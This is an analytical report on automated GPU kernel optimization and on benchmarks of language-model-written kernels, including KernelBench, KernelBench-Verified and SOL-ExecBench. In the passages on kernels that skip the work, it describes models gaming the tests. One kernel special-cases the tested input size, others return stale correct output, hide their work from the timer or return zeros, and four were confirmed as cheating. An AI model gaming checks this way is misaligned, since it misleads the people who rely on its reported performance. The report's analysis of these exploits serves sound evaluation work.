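This control takes more work even in trivial programs. In September 2025 the blogger msuiche, in *gluon when triton isnt low level enough*, converted a kernel that only copies numbers. Both the Triton and Gluon versions needed a block size, but the Gluon version also had to specify one number per thread, 32 threads per group, four groups, and the order in which to lay them out, so that 128 threads copy 128 numbers at a time.

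TileLang, which uses TVM's compiler, lets programmers write at the level of tiles but choose memory placement and layout where they want to. NVIDIA's CUDA Tile, released in December 2025, works at about the same level as Triton. Programmers write operations on tiles, and NVIDIA's compiler maps them to the hardware. Its attraction is that NVIDIA also designs the chips, so it can update the compiler at the same time.

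Gluon widens the set of programs that a person can write, whereas Halide's schedulers and Ansor widened the set that a machine could search. An autotuner can still choose a Gluon kernel's numeric parameters, but an expert must first work out the kernel's structure.

### Shrinking gains or successive limits

If automated optimization saturated quickly, each new tool should have gained less than the one before:

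| Year | Tool | What it could choose | Baseline | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Halide autotuner | Order, storage and tiling of whole pipelines | Experts' code, mostly C++ | 1.2–4.4×; the 4.4 is against single-core code |
| 2016 | Halide scheduler | One level of tiling and merging | Experts' Halide schedules | About equal or better, in seconds |
| 2018 | TVM with AutoTVM | Settings in experts' templates, plus fusion | Frameworks using NVIDIA's libraries, Titan X | 1.6–3.8×; the 3.8 is for an unusual convolution |
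| 2019 | Halide scheduler | Nested tiles and moving windows | 2016 scheduler | 1.75×, or 2.35× after three hours |
| 2019 | The same | The same | Experts' Halide schedules | 1.38× after three hours; less without one poor schedule |
| 2019 | Triton | A few tile sizes | cuBLAS, GTX 1070 | About equal |
| 2020 | Ansor | Structures generated by six rules | AutoTVM | 1.0–21.8× |
| 2020 | Ansor | The same | Best alternative, V100 | Up to 1.7×, without Tensor Cores |
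| 2021 | Halide GPU scheduler | GPU schedules | Earlier automatic tools | 1.7× |
| 2021 | The same | The same | Experts trying to beat it | About equal |
| 2026 | Triton attention kernel | Settings in a programmer's kernel | FlashAttention-4, B200 | 0.37–0.48× |

Halide's average speedup over expert code fell from 2.2 in 2013 to 1.38 in 2019 and close to 1 in 2021. But the expert code had changed too. In 2013 the experts had written loops by hand, and trying a new idea could mean rewriting hundreds of lines. By 2019 they were writing Halide schedules, so they could try new ideas almost as easily as the autotuner could, and the baseline already included part of Halide's benefit.

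The gains over earlier tools show no such decline. They were factors of 1.75 to 2.35 for the 2019 scheduler and 1.7 for the GPU scheduler two years later. Ansor's range is too wide to place in a trend, and the tests all used different programs and chips.

Experiments that varied the search space on one machine are better evidence. For Halide, a better search gained 28% within the old space and 75% in the new one. Zheng and colleagues ran a similar test by limiting Ansor to roughly the programs that manual templates could express. On whole networks, a careful search of this limited space ended with slower code than random sampling of the full space.

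So the claim of quick saturation is right about individual search spaces, but the next tool often found much faster code on the same chip. Dense matrix multiplication in 32-bit arithmetic is the exception. Once Triton and cuBLAS passed 90% of peak on the GTX 1070, any further speedup on those tasks had to be less than 1.11 times, unless someone reduced the amount of arithmetic.

Most of the 2019 scheduler's gain of 1.75 times over a three-year-old tool was a one-time gain from kinds of schedule that the earlier tool had left out. It would therefore be a mistake to turn these gains into a rate, even though 1.75 times in three years corresponds to a doubling every 3.7 years, about five times as fast as Proebsting's Law. Another gain of that size would require another source of faster programs, and up to Ansor and Gluon, people had to supply each new source.

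## How language-model kernels fare against strong baselines

AVO and KernelSeek each spent days on a few attention kernels. Researchers measure how often models beat existing code on more ordinary work by giving them hundreds of smaller problems. The results depend heavily on which existing code is used as the baseline.

### KernelBench and its first results

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) contains 250 PyTorch programs for language models to replace with faster ones. Level 1 has 100 single operations, such as a matrix multiplication. Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations, which a model can merge into fewer kernels, and Level 3 has 50 complete neural networks. The model receives the PyTorch code and the input sizes, and it may rewrite any part of the program.

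The benchmark compares the new program's output with PyTorch's on five random inputs, then times both programs. The score for a chosen threshold p is:

fast_p = tasks with a correct kernel more than p times as fast as PyTorch / all tasks

Fast₀ is the share of tasks with a correct kernel, and fast₁ is the share with a kernel that is both correct and faster than PyTorch. A kernel that is 1% faster counts as much towards fast₁ as one that is ten times faster, so a high fast₁ doesn't imply a large average gain.

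In early 2025, models rarely beat PyTorch. These are fast₁ scores on an NVIDIA L40S GPU:

| Model and method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one attempt | 4% | 5% | 0% |
| OpenAI o1, one attempt | 10% | 24% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1, one attempt | 12% | 36% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, ten turns with errors and timings | 43% | 72% | 18% |

Most failed kernels crashed or gave wrong answers. Ouyang and colleagues found no working kernel that used Tensor Cores, and a matrix multiplication that doesn't use them cannot match the speed of NVIDIA's library.

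PyTorch's *KernelAgent* reports an agent that produced correct kernels for all 250 tasks, so correctness is no longer a barrier on them. On Level 1, its kernels averaged 1.56 times the speed of PyTorch's compiler at default settings. That compiler can be easy to beat on single operations because it adds overhead to every call. In the 2025 tests, DeepSeek-R1's first attempts beat the compiler on 38% of Level 1 tasks but beat ordinary PyTorch on only 12%.

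### Why scores fall under stricter tests

In July 2026, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, retested seven models on H200 GPUs. Each model made five attempts per problem without feedback, and the fastest correct kernel counted. Under the original rules, GPT-5.5's kernels averaged 1.43 times PyTorch's speed. With a faster baseline and extra tests, the average fell to 0.88, and no model averaged above 1 at any level:

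| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Problems on which it beat PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 42% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 40% |

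GPT-5.5's kernels beat PyTorch on more than half of the problems, but their average speedup was below 1 because the losses were larger than the wins. For example, if the winning kernels had averaged 1.3 times PyTorch's speed, the others would have averaged about 0.56 times.

#### A baseline with a switch turned off

Most of the drop came from turning on TF32 in the PyTorch baseline. Recent NVIDIA GPUs can use this format to multiply 32-bit numbers on their Tensor Cores, keeping fewer digits but running up to eight times as fast. PyTorch users can turn it on with one line of code, but the original benchmark left it off. A kernel that called NVIDIA's library in TF32 mode therefore looked much faster than PyTorch, although any user could have had the same speed. At Level 2, turning TF32 on in the baseline cut GPT-5.5's average from 1.67 to 0.88.

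Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the new baseline penalizes models for handing work to NVIDIA's library. Turning on TF32 is a real gain for someone who hasn't done it, but like a compiler's optimization flag, it provides that gain only once and doesn't require a language model.

#### Kernels that skip the work

KernelBench filled its inputs with random numbers between 0 and 1. One task applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged, so it had no effect on these inputs. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned the input unchanged if it had exactly the size used in the test, and computed ReLU properly for any other size. The benchmark recorded a 374-fold speedup for this kernel.

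Over 99 problems, a single speedup of 374 in place of 1 raises even the geometric mean by

374^(1/99) − 1 = 6.2%

The new tests also multiply the inputs by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. The negative inputs caught most of the shortcuts. At Level 1, the extra tests alone lowered GPT-5.5's average from 1.37 to 1.17.

Some kernels failed the new tests because of ordinary mistakes. One computed a variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, a formula that loses accuracy when the two terms are nearly equal. Its error was under 0.0001 on the original inputs and 0.236 on inputs three times as large.

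*KernelBench v0.1*, an update from the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes other faults. Some kernels did nothing and returned memory that still held PyTorch's correct answer. Others ran in a separate queue on the GPU, where the timer missed them. The lab recommends comparing every claimed time with the hardware limit. An H100 running at its peak rate needs 139 microseconds to multiply two 4096 × 4096 matrices in BF16, so a shorter reported time is almost certainly a mistake.

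Three Level 2 tasks were faulty because their correct answer is always zero. A model could therefore return zeros and score a speedup of 30 to 200 times. Zhang and colleagues dropped all three.

#### How much error to allow

A benchmark has to tolerate small errors, because a parallel program adds numbers in a different order and rounds them differently. Zhang and colleagues expected this to cause errors of about 0.0006 and allowed 0.001. But any tolerance also lets a kernel gain speed by computing less precisely. *KernelArc* (Kundu, Stoffelen and colleagues, 2026) describes a kernel whose matrix multiplications ran 4.5 times as fast in TF32 as in full 32-bit arithmetic and still passed. Whether that counts as optimization depends on how much precision the user needs.

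After these corrections, 453 kernels from the seven models were still faster than PyTorch. Zhang and colleagues had two language models review the code for cheating. Both flagged the same six kernels, and a manual check confirmed cheating in four. The remaining speedups therefore seem mostly real.

### Where merging operations pays off

The retest also included BF16, a format in which PyTorch uses Tensor Cores automatically. In BF16, GPT-5.5's kernels averaged 1.63 times PyTorch's speed at Level 2 and 1.12 times at Level 3, but still 0.90 times at Level 1. The gains came from fusing operations into fewer kernels.

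The number format greatly affected performance on one problem, a matrix multiplication followed by four simple steps. GPT-5.5 merged the four steps into one, and its kernel ran at 0.21 times PyTorch's speed in the 32-bit test and 1.70 times in BF16. Zhang and colleagues explain that Tensor Cores multiply twice as fast in BF16, so the simple steps take a larger share of the time and merging them saves more.

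Their own estimates don't fit this explanation. They put PyTorch's 32-bit time at 0.95 milliseconds, including 0.15 for the simple steps. Saving 0.15 milliseconds can't make a program nearly five times slower. More likely, the new kernel called NVIDIA's library with TF32 off while the baseline had it on. If this happened often, the Level 2 average of 0.85 understates the kernels' performance for a user who turned TF32 on for both programs, and the BF16 figure is the fairer comparison.

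The BF16 figure of 1.63 covers only the 84.5% of Level 2 problems that GPT-5.5 solved correctly. The baseline is PyTorch without its compiler. That compiler also merges operations, so it already provides part of the gain.

### The typical kernel, and the same kernel on other GPUs

*KernelBenchX* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five methods of generating Triton kernels on 176 tasks. Some methods took a single answer from a model, and others used agents that revised their code. The best method solved 30.7% of the tasks. Of all the correct kernels, 46.6% were slower than ordinary PyTorch, and the median speedup was 1.0008×, or almost none.

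The kernels were timed on six GPUs, and PyTorch was remeasured on each one. For the median kernel, the speedup on the best GPU was 2.15 times the speedup on the worst. The largest ratio was 21.4. Of the correct kernels, 18% were slower than PyTorch on the A100, compared with 76% on the L20.

This is the familiar problem of code tuned for one chip performing worse on others. The baseline makes the result harder to interpret, because the libraries behind PyTorch also do better on some chips than others. Wang and colleagues didn't ask the models to rewrite each kernel for each GPU, so their test shows that model-written kernels carry over badly, but not whether models could adapt them.

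Over three rounds of feedback, one agent raised its share of correct kernels from 18.2% to 30.7%, while the average speedup fell from 1.58 to 1.44. The later average includes newly repaired kernels, which were slower. Those repaired in the first round averaged 1.16, against 1.58 for kernels that were already correct. The agent mostly fixed bugs, and few of its 352 edits were attempts to make the code faster. In one task, it failed twice and then produced a correct kernel that ran at 0.076 times PyTorch's speed.

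### Newer models and expert code

Newer models have since overtaken all of these. In July 2026, *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) reported results from KernelBench-Mega, a test in which agents try to merge many operations into one very large kernel. Claude Fable 5's code ran 18.7 times as fast as an optimized PyTorch baseline on an RTX PRO 6000. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 14.4 times, GLM-5.2 11.1 and GPT-5.5 4.3. Only Fable 5's code did all the work for each token in a single kernel launch; the other high-scoring programs needed 4 to 14.

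An independent engineer runs this benchmark, which is separate from Stanford's. Manifund's *KernelBench an independent benchmark for AI automated GPU kernel engineering* describes runs of up to three hours and audits that disqualified several apparent wins. GPT-5.5 had the best average in *KernelBench-Verified* but the lowest of these four scores, so results from single answers may not predict how well a model does as an agent. The baseline is still PyTorch, not an expert's merged kernel. None of these tests include GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, so they probably understate what models can now do.

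*KernelShift* compares agents with several grades of existing code on the same processor. Huang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *KernelShift*, gave agents 40 tool calls to speed up each of 79 kernels on an Arm server chip. Every agent beat the compiler's -O3 output, by 2.4 to 19.8 times on average, depending on the agent and the set of kernels. The best agents compare with human-written code as follows:

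| Existing code | Kernels | Best agent's speed relative to it |
|---|---|---|
| ncnn, a general library for neural networks | 23 | 2.74× |
| llama.cpp, a program for running language models | 26 | 1.95× |
| SIMD Loops, Arm's vector examples | 24 | 1.56× |
| KleidiAI, Arm's hand-tuned kernels | 6 | 0.70× |

The ncnn code uses older vector instructions than the agents could use, so part of that gain may come from the newer hardware features. KleidiAI is the closest match to a vendor library, and the best agent beat it on two kernels and lost on four. With only six kernels, 0.70 is a rough figure, but none of the 14 main combinations of model and agent software matched KleidiAI's speed on average.

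Huang and colleagues also tested the agents on SME2, a recent Arm extension that multiplies small matrices directly and needs differently structured code. The agents' code was far slower than the experts'. This is close to the new-chip test for a difference in kind, and the agents mostly failed it. However, they were limited to 40 tool calls, a small budget compared with AVO's seven days.

In a contest at MLSys, a conference on machine-learning systems, entrants wrote kernels for the FlashInfer library. Oliaro and colleagues note that, on every kernel, agents with directions from experts beat the same agents working alone. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes one unaided search in which the agent reached only 0.32 times the speed of FlashInfer's own kernel after 40 rounds.

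#### Measuring from the hardware limit

NVIDIA's SOL-ExecBench (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) addresses weak baselines by scoring a kernel on how close it comes to the hardware limit. It contains 235 problems from 124 AI models. A kernel scores 1 if it reaches the limit and 0.5 if it matches NVIDIA's optimized baseline.

Kundu and colleagues used their system KernelArc, in which several agents work in parallel, on a few of these problems. In August 2026 its kernels ranked first on the public leaderboard for each one. Their speedups depend enormously on the baseline:

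| Task | Speedup over PyTorch reference | Speedup over optimized baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Attention projection | 1.40× | 1.06× |
| Mixture-of-experts training step | 291× | 1.13× |
| 4-bit attention | 1,327× | 43.8× |
| Paged attention | 61,973× | 144× |

The mixture-of-experts reference handles 256 parts of the network one after another, so nearly all of the 291-fold speedup was available without a new kernel. A further 144-fold gain on paged attention suggests that the "optimized" baseline for that task was poor. The first two rows are better evidence of what an agent adds to well-tuned code.

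### Speed against effort

The simplest kind of search is to have a model make many independent attempts. In *KernelBench*, the share of Level 2 tasks on which DeepSeek-V3 beat PyTorch rose from 4% with one attempt to 37% with 100. But on 34 convolution tasks, 100 attempts produced no correct kernel. More sampling helps only when the model has a reasonable chance of success on each attempt.

A model that keeps revising one kernel can get stuck. *LLM4LLM* (2026) tested three models on the Level 2 tasks with ten rounds of revision each. All three solved every task, but in several settings their kernels were slower than those from independent sampling, because the models used many rounds to repair their first workable design. Restarting with short notes on earlier attempts helped, and increasing the number of trials from 10 to 15 still improved results.

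The most detailed curve comes from Kundu and colleagues, who gave one agent eight hours to multiply 4096 × 4096 matrices in BF16 on an H100. The agent kept 17 improvements:

| Stage | Trillion operations a second | Percent of peak | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple first kernel | 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| Tiling and reuse of data | 19.3 | 2% | 4.2× |
| Tensor Cores and overlapped copying | 541 | 55% | 28× |
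| Separate thread groups for loading and multiplying | 617 | 62% | 1.14× |
| Faster output and less waiting | 720 | 73% | 1.17× |
| Caching and other refinements | 766 | 77% | 1.06× |

NVIDIA's cuBLAS reached 742 trillion operations a second in the same test, or 75% of peak. The search therefore levelled off at about the speed of expert code, and the hardware limit allows at most another 1.29-fold speedup. The lead of 24 trillion over cuBLAS is doubtful evidence of a better kernel, because the last stage of the search added 46 trillion, partly by storing a rearranged matrix between calls. Storing the matrix helps only when the same one is used again. Kundu and colleagues don't claim that the multiplication itself is faster than NVIDIA's.

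They repeated the search with eight models and plotted speed against cost. Kimi K3 passed 700 trillion operations a second after a few dollars and levelled off near 718, about 97% of cuBLAS's speed. Claude Opus 5 cost much more and reached 766. Each model had one run, so the ranking is uncertain, but most of the curves flattened well below the best result, so the chip could run faster kernels than those searches found.

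The same thing happened with the attention projection, a harder task in which a kernel must handle 16 input sizes. A single agent stalled at a score of 0.441, below NVIDIA's baseline, while several agents that shared their findings reached 0.546.

For paged attention, Kundu and colleagues held the budget at about 100 candidate kernels and ran each arrangement five times. Two agents with an unlimited shared memory achieved twice the speedup of one agent. However, each run's speedup was measured against its own starting kernel, and those kernels differed in speed. The final times differed by a factor of only 1.55 (8.5 versus 13.2 microseconds). Excluding one irregular run also weakened the statistical result, raising p from 0.047 to 0.091.

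A shorter comparison in *KernelBrain* (2026) fits this pattern. On one fused operation, a rival agent levelled off at 1.90 times the starting speed, while KernelBrain reached 2.14 in roughly the same time. By contrast, the unaided FlashInfer search found its best kernel in its 40th and last round, so it may have stopped before its gains levelled off.

### Parameters, fusion or new algorithms

KernelArc's gain on the attention projection came from better parameters. Its final program uses NVIDIA's library for the matrix multiplication instead of a new implementation, with settings chosen for each input size. It also has the library add a second matrix as it writes the result. An autotuner could have chosen the settings if a person had told it to search them.

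Fusion accounts for most of the wins over ordinary PyTorch. GPT-5.5's clearest success in *KernelBench-Verified* was GELU, a function that the PyTorch program computes in seven steps. GPT-5.5 merged them into one kernel that ran 8.5 times as fast. TVM and PyTorch's compiler already merge steps like these. Fusion doesn't guarantee speed, since many of the models' kernels used less memory than PyTorch but took longer to run.

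Changes to the algorithm are rarer and mostly familiar. In the 2025 tests, one model sped up multiplication by a diagonal matrix 13-fold by scaling each row instead of multiplying by all the zeros. For the mixture-of-experts step, KernelArc's agents computed a matrix product once and used it in two parts of the calculation, which avoided about 8.6 gigabytes of memory traffic. Neither change was available as a template setting, though a good programmer would recognize both.

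The 28-fold jump in the H100 experiment came from using different machine instructions, much as hand-written vector code had doubled ATLAS's speed on the Pentium 4. The agent had help with this step from a playbook, written by people, that listed the techniques and the order in which to try them but contained no finished kernel. The agent wrote the new code from a description, whereas ATLAS had needed an expert to write its vector code.

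## How much running time is left to save

A kernel that is faster than the vendor library's saves little time if the program spends most of its time in other code. In September 2026, Agarwal and colleagues profiled seven AI workloads on A100 GPUs to measure the addressable fraction, the share of running time spent in kernels that a tool could plausibly improve.

They sorted the kernels by name. FlashAttention, cuBLAS matrix multiplications and cuDNN convolutions counted as already optimal. Normalization, softmax, sums, table lookups and simple element-by-element steps counted as addressable, and copying counted as overhead. In the table, "ceiling" is the speedup of the whole program if every addressable kernel took no time, or 1 / (1 − addressable fraction). The last column is the team's projection of a realistic saving.

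| Workload | Already optimal | Addressable | Ceiling | Projected saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B language model, inference | 85.9% | 8.9% | 1.10× | 1.32% |
| 14B language model, training | 64.4% | 16.1% | 1.19× | 2.39% |
| 14B language model, inference | 79.8% | 16.8% | 1.20× | 2.49% |
| DLRM recommender, training | 32.5% | 41.9% | 1.72× | 6.21% |
| ResNet-50, inference | 36.8% | 46.1% | 1.86× | |
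| ResNet-50, training | 29.0% | 55.3% | 2.24× | |
| DLRM recommender, inference | 37.4% | 58.2% | 2.39× | 8.63% |

Even if the addressable kernels were infinitely fast, the 70B model would run only 1.10 times as fast, because four cuBLAS kernels took 82.8% of its time. The recommender has far more room for improvement, much of it in a single kernel that looks up rows of a large table and adds them. That kernel took 37.4% of the recommender's inference time.

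Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the addressable fraction of language models shrinks as the models grow. That is plausible, since larger models spend a larger share of their time multiplying matrices. But they profiled only two models, from different families, each at one batch size and one text length.

### How the projections work

The projections combine the profiles with tests of model-written kernels. GPT-5.6 wrote Triton kernels for 56 single-operation problems from KernelBench and got 91.1% of them right. Twenty-two of its kernels beat the fastest of three PyTorch baselines, with a median speedup of 1.235. The team timed these again in a separate process and checked how much of the output each one had written, because an earlier kernel with a recorded speedup of 283 had filled in only 0.3% of its output.

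They also wrote 12 problems based on recommenders. Model-written kernels won on five of these, with a median speedup of 1.552. The largest win, 6.9-fold, came from merging eight table lookups into one kernel. The projected saving is then:

saving = addressable fraction × share of problems won × (1 − 1/median speedup)

recommender inference: 0.582 × 0.417 × (1 − 1/1.552) = 8.6%

70B inference: 0.089 × 0.417 × (1 − 1/1.552) = 1.3%

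The second calculation applies the recommender results to a language model, but the KernelBench results are a better match because language models have few large table lookups. The paper gives the KernelBench win rate as 37% in one place and 39% in another. At those rates, and with a median speedup of 1.235, the 70B model would save only 0.6–0.7% of its running time.

The formula also treats every problem as if it took the same share of the running time. For the recommender, the saving depends almost entirely on the one large lookup kernel. Making that kernel 1.552 times as fast would save 13.3% of the total running time, more than the whole projected saving. If the attempt failed, only 20.8% of the running time would be left to work on. Some of the kernel's saving may not need a language model, since PyTorch's compiler cut the time of an embedding lookup from 0.182 to 0.044 milliseconds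 in the same study.

Agarwal and colleagues tried to speed up their existing kernels. The tile search gained 1.2%. They also asked a model to improve 11 working kernels over two rounds, which gained nothing. One of the 11 ran 67 times slower than the baseline, and the model returned it unchanged. That kernel obviously had room for improvement, so the result reflects a weak method or a weak model (the paper doesn't name the model) and doesn't show how close the kernels are to the hardware limit.

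### Is matrix multiplication already optimal?

The low ceilings for language models depend on the assumption that nobody can improve matrix multiplication or attention. Agarwal and colleagues assigned those kernels to the "already optimal" group without measuring their percent of peak.

Measurements elsewhere don't support the label if it means the hardware limit. In the KernelArc experiment on an H100, cuBLAS reached 75% of peak on a large multiplication. If the four big kernels in the 70B model were equally far from their limit, perfect replacements would save 0.828 × 0.25, or 20.7% of the running time. That is far more than the 8.9% the study counts as addressable. (The estimate is rough. A model generating text for a few users multiplies matrices by very few vectors at a time, and memory bandwidth then sets the limit.)

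Nobody has come close to achieving that 20.7%. KernelArc's best kernel was only 3% faster than cuBLAS, and even that lead was doubtful. Still, a real 3% gain on those four kernels would save 2.4% of the 70B model's time, which is more than the saving projected for all its addressable kernels combined.

Agents have made clearer progress on attention, but that progress would save little time in this profile. Attention is in the "already optimal" group, where everything except the four cuBLAS kernels takes at most 3.1% of the time in total. KernelSeek's attention speedup over the best alternative averages 7% on the B200, which would save at most 0.2% of the time here.

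Attention takes up a far larger share of running time in production. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) weighted 30 operations by their share of GPU time in traces from Alibaba clusters with more than 10,000 accelerators. One attention operation accounted for 36.1% of the total, so making it 7% faster would save 2.4% of the total. Longer texts probably explain part of the difference, because the work in attention grows with the square of the text's length.

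The traces also contained an attention kernel that was well short of optimal. On one sequence of 65,556 positions, a hand-tuned kernel from AMD's AITER library reached about 36% of the roofline because the matrix sizes suited the chip poorly. Yang and colleagues gave two models a profiler, reference kernels and a library of optimization notes. Qwen3.7-Max then wrote a kernel that ran 1.11 times as fast as AITER's, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote one that ran 1.17 times as fast. Without this help, Opus had reached only 0.78 times AITER's speed. Each figure comes from a single timed run, and even the better kernel reached only 42% of the roofline.

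Mixture-of-experts layers are another exception, although most of their work is matrix multiplication. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* reports an agent-generated kernel for such a layer that ran 1.62 times as fast as FlashInfer's, though people chose the agent's references and designed its tests. The largest operation of this kind took 10.4% of the weighted GPU time in Alibaba's traces, so the same speedup would save 4.0% of the total if it carried over to those chips.

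Large, plain matrix multiplications can therefore fairly be called "already optimal" if that means current tools gain very little on them. The phrase is a poor description of unusual shapes and newer combined operations, on which the vendor's experts have spent less time.

### Distance from the hardware limit

SOL-ExecBench, whose problems run on the B200, measures how far each kernel's running time is from the hardware limit. Lin and colleagues found almost no relationship between this distance and the kernel's speedup over PyTorch, with a correlation of 0.10 on logarithmic scales. A kernel could be ten times as fast as PyTorch and still take more than ten times the minimum time the hardware allows.

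Their score accounts for both quantities. With T_b as the baseline's time, T_k as the kernel's and T_min as the calculated minimum:

score = (T_b − T_min) / ((T_k − T_min) + (T_b − T_min))

In March 2026, NVIDIA's own agent had a median score of 0.732 out of a maximum of 1. If the baseline takes ten times the minimum running time, a kernel with this score still takes 4.3 times the minimum.

Two systems led the benchmark's public rankings that autumn. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CompoundingKernel*, describe a system from Amazon that ran more than a thousand agent sessions at once and ranked first on three of the four collections on November 11. *ForgeKernel* (2026) reports first place on the fourth, FlashInfer's kernels, at the end of October. Dividing the speedup of a perfect kernel by the speedup achieved gives the factor that remains:

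| Collection | Leading system's speedup over the baseline | Perfect kernel's speedup | Factor left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 4.04× | About 10× | 2.5 |
| Fused operations | 3.62× | About 10× | 2.8 |
| Low-precision kernels | 9.19× | About 38× | 4.1 |
| FlashInfer kernels | 5.54× | About 29× | 5.2 |

More searching of the same kind is unlikely to close these gaps quickly. In Amazon's run, the first 2% of candidates produced 81% of the total gain in score. Plain matrix multiplications and complete network layers ended furthest from the limit. On 21 of 209 problems, the final kernel was less than 1.5 times as fast as the baseline, and on two it was slower.

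#### Limits that no kernel can reach

Programs probably can't gain all of the remaining factor, because the calculated minimum running time is too low. *SOLAR* (Huang, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's tool for calculating that minimum. The tool translates a PyTorch program into simple loops, checks that the loops give the same output as the program, and counts the arithmetic operations and the bytes moved. Its usual setting treats the chip's fast memory as unlimited, so the program reads each input from main memory only once. Real caches fill up, and the program has to read some data again.

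Huang and colleagues measured this effect on KernelBench with an H100. PyTorch's single operations took on average 4.3 times the minimum calculated with unlimited fast memory, but 1.9 times the minimum calculated with a realistic cache. For fused operations, the ratio fell from 21.6 to 10.5. The same proportional corrections would reduce the table's 2.5 to about 1.1 and its 2.8 to about 1.4. These are rough guesses, because the B200 and its problems are different, but they suggest that the best kernels for single operations may have little running time left to save.

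For very small jobs, the roofline overstates how much time can be saved, because it leaves out the time a GPU needs to start a kernel. One attention operation in Alibaba's traces had a calculated minimum of about 0.06 microseconds, which is less than that startup time. An agent's version took 18 microseconds and was 1.06 times as fast as the hand-written kernel in production, but by the roofline measure both used less than half a percent of the chip. Merging such a job with its neighbours would help more than tuning it.

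This makes the main result from those traces hard to interpret. GPT-5.5, the best of six models, reached 10.7% of the roofline when Yang and colleagues weighted each operation by its share of GPU time. The models had to use a kernel language that was almost absent from their training data, and operations they failed completely counted as zero. On the typical operation, however, Claude Opus 4.7's kernels reached about a tenth of the roofline and ran at 0.99 times the speed of the deployed kernels, so the deployed kernels were probably not much closer to the roofline.

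Oliaro and colleagues likewise say that NVIDIA's production kernels run well below the hardware limit on many input shapes.

#### Using the limit to decide when to stop

Estimating the limit can also prevent wasted effort. For each of 59 KernelBench problems, Hari and colleagues took the fastest valid kernel from all their runs. These kernels averaged 3.91 times PyTorch's speed, against a calculated maximum of 7.46 times, which left room for a further speedup of about 1.9 times. The maximum assumes 16-bit arithmetic and perfect caching.

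They then replayed the logs of finished runs with two stopping rules. Once a search's best kernel had beaten PyTorch, the search ended if that kernel was within a set distance of the limit or if several attempts in a row had failed to improve on it. Depending on the model and the set-up, the best rules saved 19–43% of the tokens and kept at least 95% of the average speedup. The team picked those rules after seeing the results, so an agent that had to choose its rule beforehand would probably save less.

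Telling the agent how far it was from the limit helped weaker models most. In the restricted kernel language, this guidance raised GPT-5-mini's average speedup from 1.27 to 1.56, while GPT-5.2's fell slightly, from 2.85 to 2.79.

### What makes room for further gains

A new chip lowers the minimum time for the same work. Huang and colleagues calculate a minimum of 3.56 milliseconds for one block of a small language model on NVIDIA's older A6000 and 0.61 on the B200. A smaller number format reduces the bytes a program must move. If training could tolerate the lost precision, storing parameters and gradients in 8 bits instead of 16 would halve the minimum time of the optimizer step, which took 18.2% of the 14B model's training time and already ran at the memory limit. New model designs bring operations that experts have had less time to tune. One example is a recurrence used in place of ordinary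 attention, where the agents in Yang and colleagues' study beat the production kernel by factors of 1.20 and 1.31.

New chips can also raise the addressable share. Suppose a chip multiplies matrices three times as fast as the A100 and does everything else twice as fast. The time spent on matrix multiplication and attention, 85.9% of the 70B model's total, would shrink more than the rest, and the addressable share would rise from 8.9% to 12.5%. The profiles come from the A100, which launched in 2020, so they may understate the share on current hardware.

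### What laboratories report

Laboratories publish very few figures for whole systems. At Google DeepMind, a kernel from AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1%, about what one would expect for a language model from Agarwal and colleagues' profiles. Amazon's team plans to measure its kernels inside a working model but has not yet done so. It expects a smaller gain than the kernel speedups suggest, because the programs that serve models already use tuned libraries.

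Reports on the pace of AI research are more common, but they measure something much broader than running time. In October 2026, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). It attributed an unusually strong Gemini model to more computing power and organizational investment. A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind said that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

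The October finding is compatible with real savings from better kernels, because savings of this size would be too small to notice. If the computing power available for training doubled every year, a 1% cut in training time would make each new model available about five days earlier.

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the evaluation organization METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research. Faster kernels could have contributed, but outsiders have little means of checking. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.
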